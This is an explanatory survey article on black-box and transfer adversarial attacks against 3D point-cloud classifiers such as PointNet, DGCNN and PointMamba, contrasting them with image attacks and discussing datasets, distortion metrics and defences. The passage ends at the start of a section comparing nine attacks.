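# Black-box adversarial attacks on 3D point-cloud models, compared with attacks on images

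## Point clouds, the models that classify them, and what an attacker can see

A point cloud is a set of points in three-dimensional space that trace the surface of an object or a scene. In the simplest case, each point is three numbers, its x, y and z coordinates. The set has no order, so listing the points in a different sequence doesn't change the shape. Robots and self-driving cars use neural networks to interpret point clouds, and an attacker can deliberately make these networks fail, as with networks that classify images.

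An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model misclassify it, ideally with a change too small for a person to notice. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (Naderi and Bajić, 2023) traces the discovery to work on images by Szegedy and colleagues in 2013, and gives the example of a panda picture that a network labels a gibbon after an imperceptible change. An attacker can alter a point cloud by shifting, adding or deleting points. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's weights or its gradients, the derivatives that show how the output responds to each coordinate.

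Most of the techniques were first used on images. *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the early attacks that move points as mainly adaptations of 2D methods. Some of these methods lose much of their success on point clouds. Others still succeed, but they need more queries to the model or visibly deform the shape.

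### From scanners and CAD files to 1,024 points

Point clouds come either from sensors or from computer models. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds*, name two sensor routes: LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light, and stereo reconstruction, which recovers depth from pictures taken at different positions. Cheap depth cameras such as the Microsoft Kinect are another source. A single depth image covers only the side of the object that faces the camera, so a chair seen from the front has no points on its back. The points are also unevenly spread, which Qi, Yi and colleagues (2017), in *PointNet++*, attribute to perspective, distance from the scanner and motion, among other causes.

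A CAD model has none of these problems, because it is a mesh of flat faces from which one can sample any number of points. Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, drew 1,024 points from each mesh, with larger faces getting proportionally more of them, and rescaled the result to fit a sphere of radius 1. Later work kept this recipe, so a shift of 0.1 in an attack paper is a twentieth of the sphere's diameter.

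The standard collection of such objects is ModelNet40, which has 12,311 CAD models in 40 classes, 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. It comes from a larger collection that Wu, Song and colleagues downloaded for *3D ShapeNets* (2014) from 3D Warehouse and a search engine covering 261 CAD websites. Crowd workers checked the category labels, and the researchers then checked the models by hand and deleted stray items such as floors or a person standing next to the object. The resulting models are very clean, with each object complete and standing alone.

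ScanObjectNN, the messy counterpart, comes from *Revisiting Point Cloud Classification* (2019). Uy, Pham and colleagues cut 2,902 objects in 15 classes out of scans of 700 real indoor scenes, leaving in the holes, noise and occlusion. They published several versions, the easiest of which contains only the object's own points. Another keeps any background inside the object's bounding box. For the hardest, PB_T50_RS, they shifted the box by up to half its size along each axis, rotated it and rescaled it. They made five random variants per object and discarded any that lost more than half of the object's points. *Let Images Give You More* (2022) lists 11,416 training and 2,882 test samples for this version. *Enhancing point cloud analysis via neighbor aggregation correction* (2025), which still uses both datasets as its benchmarks, gives a figure of about 15,000 scanned objects, but most of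 those are perturbed copies of the same 2,902.

Classifiers trained on ModelNet40's CAD models do poorly on scans. Uy and colleagues trained six classifiers on ModelNet40 and tested them on scans from the 11 classes that the datasets share, with the background removed for a fairer comparison. The best classifier scored 49.3% on the easiest version of the scans and 36.8% on the hardest. When trained on the scans instead, it scored 86.2% and 78.1%, though on all 15 classes. Since ordinary accuracy carries over this badly, attack results on ModelNet40 may not carry over to scans either.

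### How the models process an unordered set

Image networks rely on a grid. Each pixel has fixed neighbours, and a convolution slides the same small filter across the whole image. A cloud of n points has no grid, and its points can be listed in n! orders, for all of which a classifier should give the same answer.

PointNet gets around this with a simple formula:

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \gamma\Big(\max_{i=1,\dots,n} h(x_i)\Big)$$

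Here h is a small network, applied identically to every point, that turns the point into a list of features (1,024 in the standard version). Max-pooling then keeps the largest value of each feature across all the points, and a second network, γ, turns those maxima into class scores. Because a maximum does not depend on the order of the points, neither does the output. Max-pooling also means that a limited set of critical points determines the output. Qi and colleagues compared max-pooling with the alternatives on ModelNet40. Sorting the points and feeding them to an ordinary network gave 45.0% accuracy, a recurrent network gave 78.5%, and averaging the features gave 83.8%. Max-pooling gave 87.1%, and adding two networks that align the input and the features raised that to 89.2%.

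PointNet does not use a point's neighbours when computing its features, since h processes each point alone. PointNet++ adds neighbourhoods. It first picks spread-out centres by farthest point sampling, in which each new centre is the point farthest from all the centres so far. It then gathers the points within some radius of each centre, expresses their coordinates relative to it, and runs a small PointNet on each group. Repeating this on the outputs gives features of larger and larger regions, much as an image network builds up from small patches.

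Wang and colleagues' DGCNN links each point to its 20 nearest neighbours. For a point $x_i$ and a neighbour $x_j$, a learned function takes in $x_i$ and the offset $x_j - x_i$, and the new feature of $x_i$ is the maximum of the function's outputs over its neighbours. Unusually, the network recomputes the links at every layer, using distance between features instead of distance in space. Points on two legs of a table can therefore become neighbours in the deeper layers even though they are far apart. Recomputing the links raised accuracy on ModelNet40 by about 0.7 percentage points.

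Transformers go further and relate every point to every other point. In *PCT* (Guo, Mu and colleagues, 2020), each layer computes a weight for every pair of points and uses these weights to sum the features for each point. The order of the points does not affect the sum, so the architecture suits point sets without the position codes that language models use. A direct adaptation of the language architecture scored 91.0% on ModelNet40. Passing on the difference between a layer's input and its attention output, together with a change in how the weights are normalised, raised this to 92.0%. Grouping nearby points before the attention layers raised it further to 93.2%.

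The price of comparing all pairs is that the cost grows with the square of the number of elements. PointMamba, from Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *PointMamba*, replaces attention with a state-space model, which processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a running summary forward:

$$h_t = \bar{A}h_{t-1} + \bar{B}x_t$$

The computation this takes grows only linearly, but now order matters, and a set of points has none. Liang and colleagues impose one by choosing 64 key points and listing them twice, first along a Hilbert curve (a path that winds through space so that neighbours on the path are usually close together) and then along a transposed version of the curve. Each key point stands for a patch of 32 nearby points, and because each patch appears twice, the network processes 128 in all. With a random order instead, accuracy on the version of ScanObjectNN that includes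 background fell from 94.3% to 92.6%.

The table gives overall accuracy in percent, as Liang and colleagues report it.

| Model | How it combines points | ModelNet40 | ScanObjectNN, hardest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | one maximum over all points | 89.2 | 68.0 |
| PointNet++ | small PointNets on nested groups | 90.7 | 77.9 |
| DGCNN | links to 20 neighbours, redrawn at each layer | 92.9 | 78.1 |
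| PCT | weights between all pairs | 93.2 | – |
| PointMamba | one pass along an ordered sequence | 93.6 | 89.3 |

The newest design, PointMamba, is less than five percentage points more accurate than the oldest on CAD models, but more than twenty points more accurate on the scans. It was also pre-trained on another collection of shapes, so its architecture does not account for the whole gap on the scans. The differences in how these networks combine points matter more to an attacker. A change that disrupts PointNet's maxima may not disrupt a model that uses a graph or a sequence. Tang and colleagues chose PointNet, DGCNN, PCT and PointMamba as their test models because they differ in this way.

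### Levels of access

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the full target model, including its weights. The attacker can then easily compute which way to move each coordinate of every point to raise the model's error, and shift the points in small steps accordingly. Outsiders seldom have this access. Huang, Dong and colleagues (2022) point out in *Shape-invariant 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* that even people whose job is to test a model's robustness usually cannot get its details, because companies protect them as trade secrets.

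Naderi and Bajić define a black-box attacker as one who has only the model's inputs and outputs, and use "gray-box" for partial knowledge of the internals. But "outputs" can mean different things. If the target returns its confidence in every class, the attacker can move one point slightly, submit the cloud again and check whether confidence in the true class fell from, say, 0.91 to 0.88. This is a score-based attack, and each query (one input submitted, one answer received) shows how much the confidence changed, even when the label stays the same.

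If the target returns only the label, most small changes to the cloud leave the output unchanged. Each query then reveals only which side of a decision boundary the cloud is on. Attacks under this restriction are called hard-label attacks, though Huang and colleagues use the term "decision-based". They ought to need more queries, and the number of queries is the natural way to compare attacks because a real service may charge for each one or notice many near-identical inputs.

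A transfer attack needs no queries. The attacker trains or downloads a surrogate, a model to which they have full access, computes an adversarial example against it, and then submits the finished example to the target in the hope that both models make the same mistake. Tang and colleagues write the problem this way, for a cloud P with true label y, a surrogate $f_s$ and a perturbation δ:

$$\min_{\delta}\; L_{\text{mis}}(f_s, P+\delta, y) + \lambda\, L_{\text{per}}(P, P+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(P, P+\delta) \le \varepsilon$$

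The first term falls as the surrogate's error grows. The second penalises geometric distortion, λ sets the balance between the two, and the change cannot exceed ε. The optimisation does not use the target $f_t$, which is only needed afterwards to check whether the attack succeeded, meaning $f_t(P+\delta) \neq y$. The success rate varies greatly with the attack and the pair of models.

In a no-box attack, the attacker makes the adversarial example without querying the target or using any other classifier as a surrogate, relying only on general knowledge of shapes.

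In practice, attacks can mix these categories. Huang and colleagues use a surrogate to find the most sensitive points, then move those points one at a time while querying the target for scores. This is a score-based attack, but it also assumes access to a surrogate, which a purely query-based attack does not. When comparing two black-box methods on query counts, it helps to check whether either one started with a surrogate.

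The attacker's goal also matters. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs a particular label the attacker chose beforehand. For a chair in ModelNet40, any of 39 wrong labels counts as success for an untargeted attack, but only one does for a targeted attack, so a targeted success rate of 50% may be more impressive than an untargeted rate of 80%.

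### Measuring success and distortion

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked inputs that the target misclassifies or, in a targeted attack, assigns to the chosen class. By the accuracies above, PointNet misclassifies about 11% of ModelNet40 and 32% of the hardest scans even without an attack. Unless the experimenters first exclude the clouds that the target already misclassifies, an attack that does nothing can still have a substantial ASR. Tang and colleagues probably excluded them, since they report transfer rates as low as 1.4% against DGCNN, well below its usual error of about 7%.

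A success rate also means little without knowing how far the attacker could move the points. The most common perturbation budget is a limit on each coordinate:

$$\max_{i,\,c}\; |p'_{i,c} - p_{i,c}| \le \varepsilon$$

where $p_{i,c}$ is coordinate c (x, y or z) of the original point i, and $p'_{i,c}$ is the same coordinate after the attack. This is the $\ell_\infty$ norm of the change. Tang and colleagues use ε = 0.18 and ε = 0.45. These are generous. In a cloud that fits a sphere of radius 1, the larger limit lets a point travel almost half the radius along each axis at once. A cap that loose will not keep a shape looking natural by itself, which is why the objective above has a distortion penalty too. Other norms are possible: $\ell_2$ measures the overall Euclidean size of the change, and $\ell_0$ counts how much of the cloud has changed at all.

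All of these norms compare a point with its own earlier position, so they break down once the attacker adds or deletes points. Chamfer and Hausdorff distance avoid the problem by matching each point to the nearest point of the other cloud. Measured from the adversarial cloud P′ to the original P, they are

$$C(P',P) = \frac{1}{|P'|}\sum_{p'\in P'} \min_{p\in P}\|p'-p\|^2 \qquad\qquad H(P',P) = \max_{p'\in P'}\,\min_{p\in P}\|p'-p\|$$

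Chamfer distance is an average, and Hausdorff distance is the single worst case.

Papers define the Chamfer and Hausdorff distances differently. Naderi and Bajić square both distances and add up the Chamfer terms in both directions, with averaging as an option. Their Hausdorff formula starts from the original points, while their verbal description starts from the adversarial ones. A worked example shows how much these details can matter.

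An attacker could alter a cloud of 1,024 points by moving a single point by 0.3 or by moving every point by 0.01. If the nearest original point to each moved point is its own old position, the first change adds $0.3^2/1024$, or about 0.00009, to the squared Chamfer distance, and the second adds $0.01^2$, or 0.0001.

| Change | Chamfer, squared | Chamfer, not squared | Hausdorff, not squared |
|---|---|---|---|
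| One point moves by 0.3 | 0.00009 | 0.0003 | 0.3 |
| All 1,024 points move by 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The two clouds are about equally distorted by squared Chamfer distance. By Hausdorff distance, the cloud with the stray point is thirty times worse, which is arguably closer to what a person would notice. By unsquared Chamfer distance, that cloud is less distorted than the other by a factor of more than thirty.

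Hausdorff distance also depends on the direction in which it is measured. Measuring from the original cloud to the adversarial one understates how far the outlier moved, because the nearest point to its old position is a neighbour that never moved. If 1,024 points are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, that neighbour is only about 0.1 away, so the distance is about 0.1 instead of 0.3.

The assumption about nearest points is safe for shifts of 0.01, given that spacing. For the shift of 0.3, it holds only if the point moves off into empty space. If the point slides along the surface instead, it ends up close to another original point, and both distances stay small however far it moved. The coordinate limit of 0.18 rules out a move of 0.3 along one axis but allows a move of 0.3 split equally over the three axes, because each coordinate then changes by only about 0.173.

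Chamfer and Hausdorff distance can also rank real attacks differently by how hard they are to spot. Tang and colleagues measured the distortion of several attacks on PointNet. KNN had about half the Chamfer distance of AdvPC (0.00046 against 0.00089) but three times its Hausdorff distance (0.021 against 0.007).

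## How point clouds differ from images as a target

Xiang, Qi and Li (2018), in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, gave three reasons why attacks designed for images do not suit point clouds. A point cloud has no regular grid of pixel values for the attacker to alter slightly. Its points can go anywhere in space, so the attacker has far more possible changes to search through. The usual norms for measuring the size of a change also fit badly, because the data are irregular and the number of points can change.

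Despite these difficulties, Xiang and colleagues' own attack succeeded in all 2,250 attempts. With full access to PointNet, they adapted an optimisation attack from images, moving existing points until PointNet output a class they had chosen and penalising the $\ell_2$ size of the change. An attacker who has the gradients can use them to adjust coordinates just as they would pixel values. Black-box attacks are harder, probably more because of how the networks process the data than because of the data themselves. Max-pooling, neighbour graphs and random sampling all make it harder to learn from the target's outputs.

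### Coordinates instead of pixel values

An image is a list of brightness values at fixed positions. If an attacker brightens one pixel, every pixel keeps its place and its neighbours. In a point cloud, the values are the positions of the points, so changing them alters the geometry.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), one of the simplest image attacks, shows what this does. It moves every input number by the same amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss J:

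$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(f(x), y)\big)$$

A grey pixel can only get brighter or darker, so taking the sign of its gradient loses little. A point has three coordinates, and if all three have nonzero gradients, the sign step moves the point along one of eight diagonals, whichever way the surface faces. Liu, Yu and Su (2019), in *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, tried two alternatives that let points move in any direction. Scaling the gradient of the whole cloud to a fixed length concentrates the movement on the points with the largest gradients, which creates outliers. Scaling each point's gradient separately avoids the outliers by giving every moving point a step of the same length. Over several steps, all three versions fooled the networks about equally often in preliminary tests, so the choice mostly affects how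 the resulting cloud looks.

Image attackers can reduce the number of values they search over by using smooth patterns, in which neighbouring pixels change together. Point clouds have no grid to define neighbours, so attackers have to build such patterns from distances instead. *Adversarial Shape Perturbations on 3D Point Clouds* (Liu, Yu and Su, 2019) does this with 30 "sink points", each of which pulls nearby points towards it with a strength that fades with distance. For a cloud of 1,024 points, the attack optimises only the 90 coordinates of the sinks. It still fooled PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN at least 99.8% of the time, though with full access to their weights.

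The lack of order in a point cloud matters mainly when an attack compares or combines two separate clouds. An attack that shifts points keeps them in a fixed list, so each point can be matched to its starting position, and the networks ignore the order. But suppose a cloud has two points, (0,0,0) and (1,0,0). Listing them in reverse leaves the shape unchanged, yet a coordinate-by-coordinate comparison finds that both points have moved by 1. Tsai, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Adversarial Objects against Deep Learning Models*, chose Chamfer distance over the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms for this reason. The Chamfer distance in this example is correctly zero. Averaging two clouds has the same problem, which matters for some attacks that see only the predicted label.

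### Points can go anywhere

Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, but a point can move any distance unless the attacker or the experimenter sets a limit. Tan and Kotthaus (2021), in *Explainability-Aware One Point Attack for Point Cloud Neural Networks*, used this freedom to attack networks by moving a single point. They chose the point that contributed most to the prediction according to Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real one, and moved it following the network's gradient. This fooled PointNet 98.7% of the time, PointNet++ 99.1% and DGCNN 90.9%.

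The point had to move 0.845 on average for PointNet, where the whole object has a radius of about 1. Only 41.2% of the attacked clouds stayed inside the box from −1 to 1 that holds all the original shapes. Tan and Kotthaus also tried the attack on an image network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Changing one pixel worked 1.2% of the time when the pixel had to stay within its normal range, and 51.7% of the time without that limit. The datasets and networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but unlimited movement clearly accounts for much of the attack's power. It also makes the attack easy to detect, and a simple outlier filter flagged 98.6% of the one-point clouds.

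An attacker can also add points to a cloud, but cannot add pixels to an image of fixed size. Xiang and colleagues avoided searching all of space by starting each new point as a copy of a critical point and then shifting it. A copy in exactly the same place as its original changes none of PointNet's maxima, so the attack starts from the unaltered prediction. Most copies hardly moved and could be discarded. On average, 51 points ended up visibly off the original surface when the attack penalised Chamfer distance, and 88 when it penalised Hausdorff distance. Every attempt again reached its chosen class. Adding the points in compact balls succeeded less often, in 78.8% of attempts with one ball and 99.3% with three.

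### Small norms can leave visible spikes

A norm is a useful limit on an image attack because noise with a small norm is hard to see. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds*, explain that the image's own patterns mask faint noise from viewers. A point cloud has no texture or shading to mask it. People judge its shape mostly from depth and outline, so a point that leaves the surface looks like a spike.

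Wen and colleagues' attack, GeoA³, penalises Chamfer distance, Hausdorff distance and changes in local curvature. They showed 128 online participants an original cloud beside two adversarial versions, one from GeoA³ and one from Xiang and colleagues' $\ell_2$ attack, and asked which looked more like the original. Participants picked the GeoA³ version in 82% of 1,500 trials. Both attacks had fooled PointNet every time, so comparing success rates would not have shown this difference.

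Keeping the moved points on the object's surface avoids spikes but makes the attack much less successful. When Liu and colleagues projected each moved point back onto the mesh it came from, the success rate of their iterative gradient attack fell from 90.1% to 26.0% on PointNet and from 96.4% to 24.5% on PointNet++. Clipping each point's movement to the average spacing between neighbouring points reduced success less, to 77.0% on PointNet and 91.2% on PointNet++. So some of the success of image attacks applied to point clouds comes from changes that a person would notice.

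### Why most single-point moves do nothing

Suppose a cloud has three points and PointNet computes two features for each, with values (5,1), (2,4) and (3,3). Max-pooling keeps the largest value of each feature, 5 from the first point and 4 from the second, so the pooled result is (5,4) and the third point contributes nothing.

For feature k, write the pooled value as $g_k = \max_i h_k(x_i)$. The gradient of the loss L with respect to a point $x_i$ is then

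$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{k\,:\,x_i \text{ has the largest } h_k} \frac{\partial L}{\partial g_k}\,\nabla h_k(x_i)$$

The sum covers only the features in which the point has the largest value. The third point has no such features, so its gradient is exactly zero, and it stays zero until the point's first feature passes 5 or its second passes 4. If neither feature can change by more than s per unit of distance, the point can move any distance below 1/s without changing the output.

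| Change to the cloud | Pooled result |
|---|---|
| None | (5, 4) |
| Third point moves, features become (3.5, 3.9) | (5, 4) |
| Third point moves, features become (3, 4.2) | (5, 4.2) |
| First point moves, features become (2, 1) | (3, 4) |
| First point moves, features become (9, 1) | (9, 4) |

As the last two rows show, moving the first point can't lower the pooled first feature below 3, because the third point then supplies the maximum, but it can raise the feature without limit. This is probably why attacks on PointNet tend to move a few points far outwards. When Tan and Kotthaus adjusted an input to maximise one of PointNet's outputs, the optimisation mostly moved a handful of extreme points away from the object.

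With a real PointNet, most points are like the third one. *Learning to Sample* (2018) reports an average of 429 critical points out of 1,024 on the ModelNet40 test set, which leaves 595 with no gradient. If an attacker moves a random point very slightly, there is about a 58% chance that the scores won't change, and the attacker will have used a query to learn only that the point isn't critical. Moving every point at once avoids this, since some of them will be critical, but then the attacker can't tell which movement changed the score.

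The region where added points have no effect can also be large. Qi and colleagues passed every position in a cube around the object through PointNet and kept those whose features did not exceed the pooled values. An attacker can add any points from the resulting "upper-bound shape" to the cloud without changing PointNet's output.

Image networks use max-pooling too, but usually over small windows such as 2 × 2, as Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*. Each pooled value is then the largest of 4, whereas in PointNet it is the largest of 1,024.

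Max-pooling makes PointNet insensitive to most points and very sensitive to a few. Tan and Kotthaus retrained PointNet with other kinds of pooling and repeated their one-point attack:

| Pooling | Accuracy (%) | One-point attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 87.1 | 98.7 |
| Average | 83.8 | 44.8 |
| Sum | 76.7 | 16.7 |
| Median | 74.5 | 0.9 |

One stray point can hardly shift a median, so the last row makes sense. But median pooling isn't safe against every attack. Sun and colleagues trained PointNet on adversarial examples, then attacked it by moving all the points by up to 0.05 per coordinate. The network classified 7.5% of the attacked clouds correctly with median pooling, compared with 16.1% with max pooling and 25.1% with sum pooling.

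The zero gradients are clearest in PointNet, where each point's features depend only on that point. In DGCNN, a point also affects the features of the points that have it as a neighbour, so it can influence the output in more ways, and probably fewer points have zero gradient.

### Neighbour graphs that change as points move

Each pixel's neighbours are fixed, so the output of an ordinary convolutional network varies continuously as a pixel changes, although its slope can change abruptly. PointNet's output also varies continuously as a point moves, but DGCNN's can jump because moving a point can change which points are linked.

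Suppose a point is linked to its 20 nearest neighbours, and the 20th is 0.100 away while the 21st is 0.101 away. Moving the 20th outwards by 0.002 swaps them. If the old neighbour had the largest value of some feature, say 7, and the largest value among the new set of neighbours is 5, the feature drops abruptly from 7 to 5. In the deeper layers, where links depend on features, one small movement may also change links between distant parts of the object.

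An ordinary gradient computation treats the current links between neighbouring points as fixed, so it misses the jump in loss when neighbours swap. An attacker who estimates the gradient from queries can instead greatly overestimate the slope near a jump. For example, if the loss rises at a rate of 0.5 per unit of distance and a swap adds a sudden 0.05, a test step of 0.001 that crosses the swap changes the loss by 0.0505. This implies a slope of 50.5, about a hundred times too steep. A test step of 0.1 across the same swap gives a slope of 1, only twice the true value. Larger test steps therefore reduce this error near a jump, but they blur detail elsewhere.

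Something similar happens in other networks. Some, such as PointNet++, group points around sampled centres, so moving a point can shift it from one group to another. If the network uses farthest point sampling, the move can also change which centres it picks, and because each choice depends on the earlier ones, one change can alter every later centre. The network in *Point Transformer V2* (2022) avoids this sampling by pooling all the points in each cell of a uniform grid, but a point that crosses the edge of a cell still changes group.

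Some evidence suggests that DGCNN is harder to attack by simply following the gradient. In shape-perturbation experiments by Liu and colleagues, an iterative gradient attack fooled PointNet 99.1% of the time and PointNet++ 100%, but DGCNN only 42.0%. They did not test whether DGCNN's changing graph caused the difference. An attack with a Chamfer penalty, which used a stronger optimiser and could make larger changes, fooled DGCNN 99.6% of the time. So DGCNN isn't robust, and the jumps caused by its changing graph are at most an obstacle to the simplest methods.

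### The same cloud can get different answers

Farthest point sampling needs a first point, and many implementations pick it at random. A different first point changes the centres and groups, and sometimes the label the model gives the same cloud. An image classifier normally has no comparable random step at inference, so the same picture gets the same answer each time.

Tan and Kotthaus measured how much the random seed affects their one-point attack. They attacked PointNet++ with one seed and then classified the finished examples with other seeds. Only 9.4% still fooled the network. The figure was 17.8% for PointMLP, which also uses farthest point sampling, and 100% for PointNet and DGCNN, which don't. The attack probably fails under other seeds because the moved point is no longer among the sampled centres.

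This is close to the worst case, because the whole attack depends on one point. An attack that moves hundreds of points should be affected less. Still, an attack on PointNet++ that succeeds 99% of the time with a fixed seed may do much worse against a service that draws a new seed for each query.

Random sampling also makes scores noisy. If the target's confidence falls by 0.01 after a small change to the cloud, the attacker can't be sure whether the change or the new sample caused it. Repeating each query and averaging the scores helps, but 16 repeats cut the noise only by a factor of four. Tsai and colleagues used 16 repeats when they tested their attacks, because each repeat drew a fresh sample of 1,024 or 2,048 points from a 10,000-point cloud. They also drew a new subset at every step of the optimisation, so that the attack could not rely on particular points being present. This takes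 no extra work in a white-box attack, but a black-box attacker who did the same would get a noisy score at every step.

### Far fewer numbers to search

A cloud of 1,024 points has 3,072 coordinates, three per point. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, has 150,528 values, 49 times as many. The cloud has as many values as a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels.

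Judged by dimension alone, point clouds should be easier to search than images. The most basic way to estimate a gradient is to nudge each input number up and then down, which takes 6,144 queries for the cloud and 301,056 for the image. An attacker who knew PointNet's 429 critical points would need to nudge only their 1,287 coordinates. More efficient methods need far fewer queries for either kind of input, so the real gap may be smaller than 49-fold.

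Having fewer numbers to change can also hurt the attacker. In a linear model with n inputs, all with weights of about the same size w, moving every input by ε in the harmful direction changes the score by about nwε, so for equal w and ε the effect on the image would be 49 times larger than on the point cloud. Real networks aren't linear, and a coordinate is not on the same scale as a pixel value, but it is probably still true that an image attacker can combine a great many changes that are too small to see, while a point-cloud attacker needs a larger effect from each change.

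### Early evidence that point clouds were safer

Some of the first experiments seemed to show that point-cloud networks were more robust than image networks. Xiang and colleagues ran FGSM against LeNet, an early convolutional network, on MNIST digits. They turned each attacked image into pure black and white, sampled 256 points from the digit, and gave the points to a PointNet. As a control, they also gave the black-and-white images to LeNet. The table shows accuracy in percent, with ε as a fraction of the brightness range.

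| ε | LeNet, attacked image | LeNet, black and white | PointNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.2 | 98.9 | 99.0 |
| 0.2 | 35.5 | 93.3 | 98.1 |
| 0.4 | 12.0 | 75.4 | 94.1 |
| 0.5 | 9.0 | 28.0 | 63.8 |

They concluded that PointNet is more robust than traditional convolutional networks, and credited part of this to max-pooling. But the control suggests that most of the gap came simply from converting the images to black and white. At ε = 0.2, PointNet scored 62.6 percentage points higher than LeNet on the attacked images, and the conversion accounted for 57.8 of those points. Rounding each pixel to black or white erases most changes smaller than half the brightness range, which would also explain why accuracy drops so steeply at ε = 0.5.

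The more serious problem is that the adversarial examples in this experiment were made for LeNet, not PointNet. Tan and Kotthaus object that such examples may not be effective against a network designed for points. They draw the opposite conclusion, that point-cloud networks look more vulnerable, by comparing their one-point success rates with the 71.66% that an earlier one-pixel attack achieved on images. This comparison is also unfair, because the one-pixel attack was black-box and kept pixel values within their normal range, while Tan and Kotthaus used gradients and let the point go anywhere.

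Liu and colleagues argued in 2019 that point-cloud classifiers are vulnerable to attack but easier to defend than image classifiers. They tested defences on a PointNet trained on 16 easily distinguished classes from ModelNet40. An iterative gradient attack caused errors on 74.2% of the clouds. Training on adversarial examples cut this to 37.1%, removing the 100 points with the largest gradients cut it to 19.9%, and removing outliers cut it to 16.2%. Removing outliers caused errors on only 2.6% of the unattacked clouds.

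Their explanation is based on max-pooling, which gives some points zero gradient. A gradient attack can't move these points, so they stay on the original surface. Once a defence deletes the outliers, the maxima come from the unmoved points and the network recovers the right shape. Images have no comparable set of untouched pixels, and a defence can't delete pixels as freely.

The mechanism is plausible, but later attacks showed that the result depended heavily on the gradient attacks leaving outliers. In their second 2019 paper, Liu and colleagues deformed whole regions of the surface instead of scattering points. After outlier removal, their three shape attacks still fooled PointNet 81.6–86.8% of the time, compared with 56.9% for the iterative gradient attack. They also tried to reach the hidden points directly by randomly deleting about half of the cloud in each step of the gradient attack.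 This raised the attack's success against outlier removal on PointNet from 56.9% to 70.1%, but lowered its success on an undefended PointNet++ from 100% to 59.6%, so the method seems to suit PointNet specifically.

Wen and colleagues found an even larger difference between attacks. Deleting the 1% most isolated points cut the success rate of Xiang and colleagues' targeted attack from 100% to 1.4%, while GeoA³, with its penalties on distance and curvature, still succeeded 83.5% of the time. Deleting 20% of the points reduced GeoA³'s success rate to 11.7%.

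An attacker who knows about the defence can do better still. Sun and colleagues tested DUP-Net, which removes outliers and then fills the cloud back in with a second network. Accuracy stayed at 84.5% when they attacked only the classifier behind it, close to the 86.3% on clean clouds. It fell to zero when they attacked the whole system, treating the removal step as a fixed mask so that gradients could pass through the remaining points, though the perturbations had to be about twice as large (1.62 against 0.77 in average $\ell_2$ norm). They also reached 100% success against a defence that detects and masks suspicious regions.

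These later attacks all used the target's gradients, so they don't establish how well the defences hold up against a black-box attacker. They do show that the 2019 finding was mainly about image attacks carried over with few changes. Newer gradient attacks are more specific to point clouds. For example, *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification* (2025) combines gradient weighting and adaptive step sizes with splitting the cloud into random sub-clouds. Splitting should also expose some of the points that max-pooling would otherwise hide.

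## How often adversarial point clouds fool a model they were not made for

Image attacks adapted to point clouds with few changes almost never transfer between models. The best attack designed for transfer succeeds about half the time on ModelNet40 and more often on real scans.

### Early tests

In 2018, Xiang and colleagues tested the point clouds they had made to fool PointNet on PointNet++, DGCNN and two other PointNets, one trained on augmented data and one trained from different random starting weights. These models almost never predicted the label the attack had aimed for. The table shows the percentage of clouds for which they predicted any wrong label.

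| Attack on PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN | PointNet, augmented data | PointNet, other starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting points | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| Adding points, Hausdorff penalty | 8.9 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 7.4 |
| Adding points, Chamfer penalty | 3.6 | 7.4 | 5.7 | 7.8 |
| Adding three clusters | 8.9 | 16.9 | 46.5 | 48.3 |
| Adding three miniature aeroplanes | 9.6 | 16.5 | 34.5 | 39.2 |

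Shifting points fooled the original PointNet every time but fooled a PointNet with other starting weights only 5.5% of the time, so an attack can fail to transfer even when the architecture is the same. This is probably partly because Xiang and colleagues searched for the smallest change that still worked. Such a change leaves a cloud barely on the wrong side of PointNet's decision boundary, and a model whose boundary lies slightly further out will still classify it correctly. Clusters, which are a much larger change, fooled the other PointNets nearly half the time but DGCNN only 16.9% of the time, so architecture matters too.

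In *Nudge Attacks on Point-Cloud DNNs*, Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2020) reported much better transfer from moving only a few points. Point clouds made to fool PointNet also fooled DGCNN 33.5% of the time with one point moved and 69.5% with 150 moved. Zhao and colleagues compared these rates with the 16.9% that Xiang and colleagues got from clusters and the 16.5% they got from aeroplanes.

The comparison is uneven, though, because Xiang and colleagues aimed for a particular wrong class and kept distortion low, while the nudge attack succeeds with any wrong class and doesn't limit how far a point can travel in total. In the one-point version, the average $\ell_2$ size of the change was 1.68, well over the object's radius if the clouds had the usual scaling. The point counts also look doubtful, since Zhao and colleagues list 768 edited points for the three clusters, but Xiang and colleagues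 describe 32 points per cluster, or 96 in total.

Oddly, the one-point attack made for PointNet fooled PointNet only 25.0% of the time, less often than it fooled DGCNN. Attacking DGCNN directly worked 36.5% of the time, just three percentage points more often than using PointNet's gradients. Perhaps a stray point far from the object makes DGCNN misclassify the object, whichever model the attacker used to place the point. A control with random points on DGCNN would show whether this is right. On PointNet, moving one random point by a similar distance changed the label 12.0% of the time.

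### Nine attacks on four models

Tang and colleagues published a much wider comparison in 2026, testing nine attacks with each of four models in turn as the surrogate. The two early attacks among them are 3D-Adv, the point-shifting attack by Xiang and colleagues, and KNN, the attack by Tsai and colleagues, which also penalises large gaps between neighbouring points.

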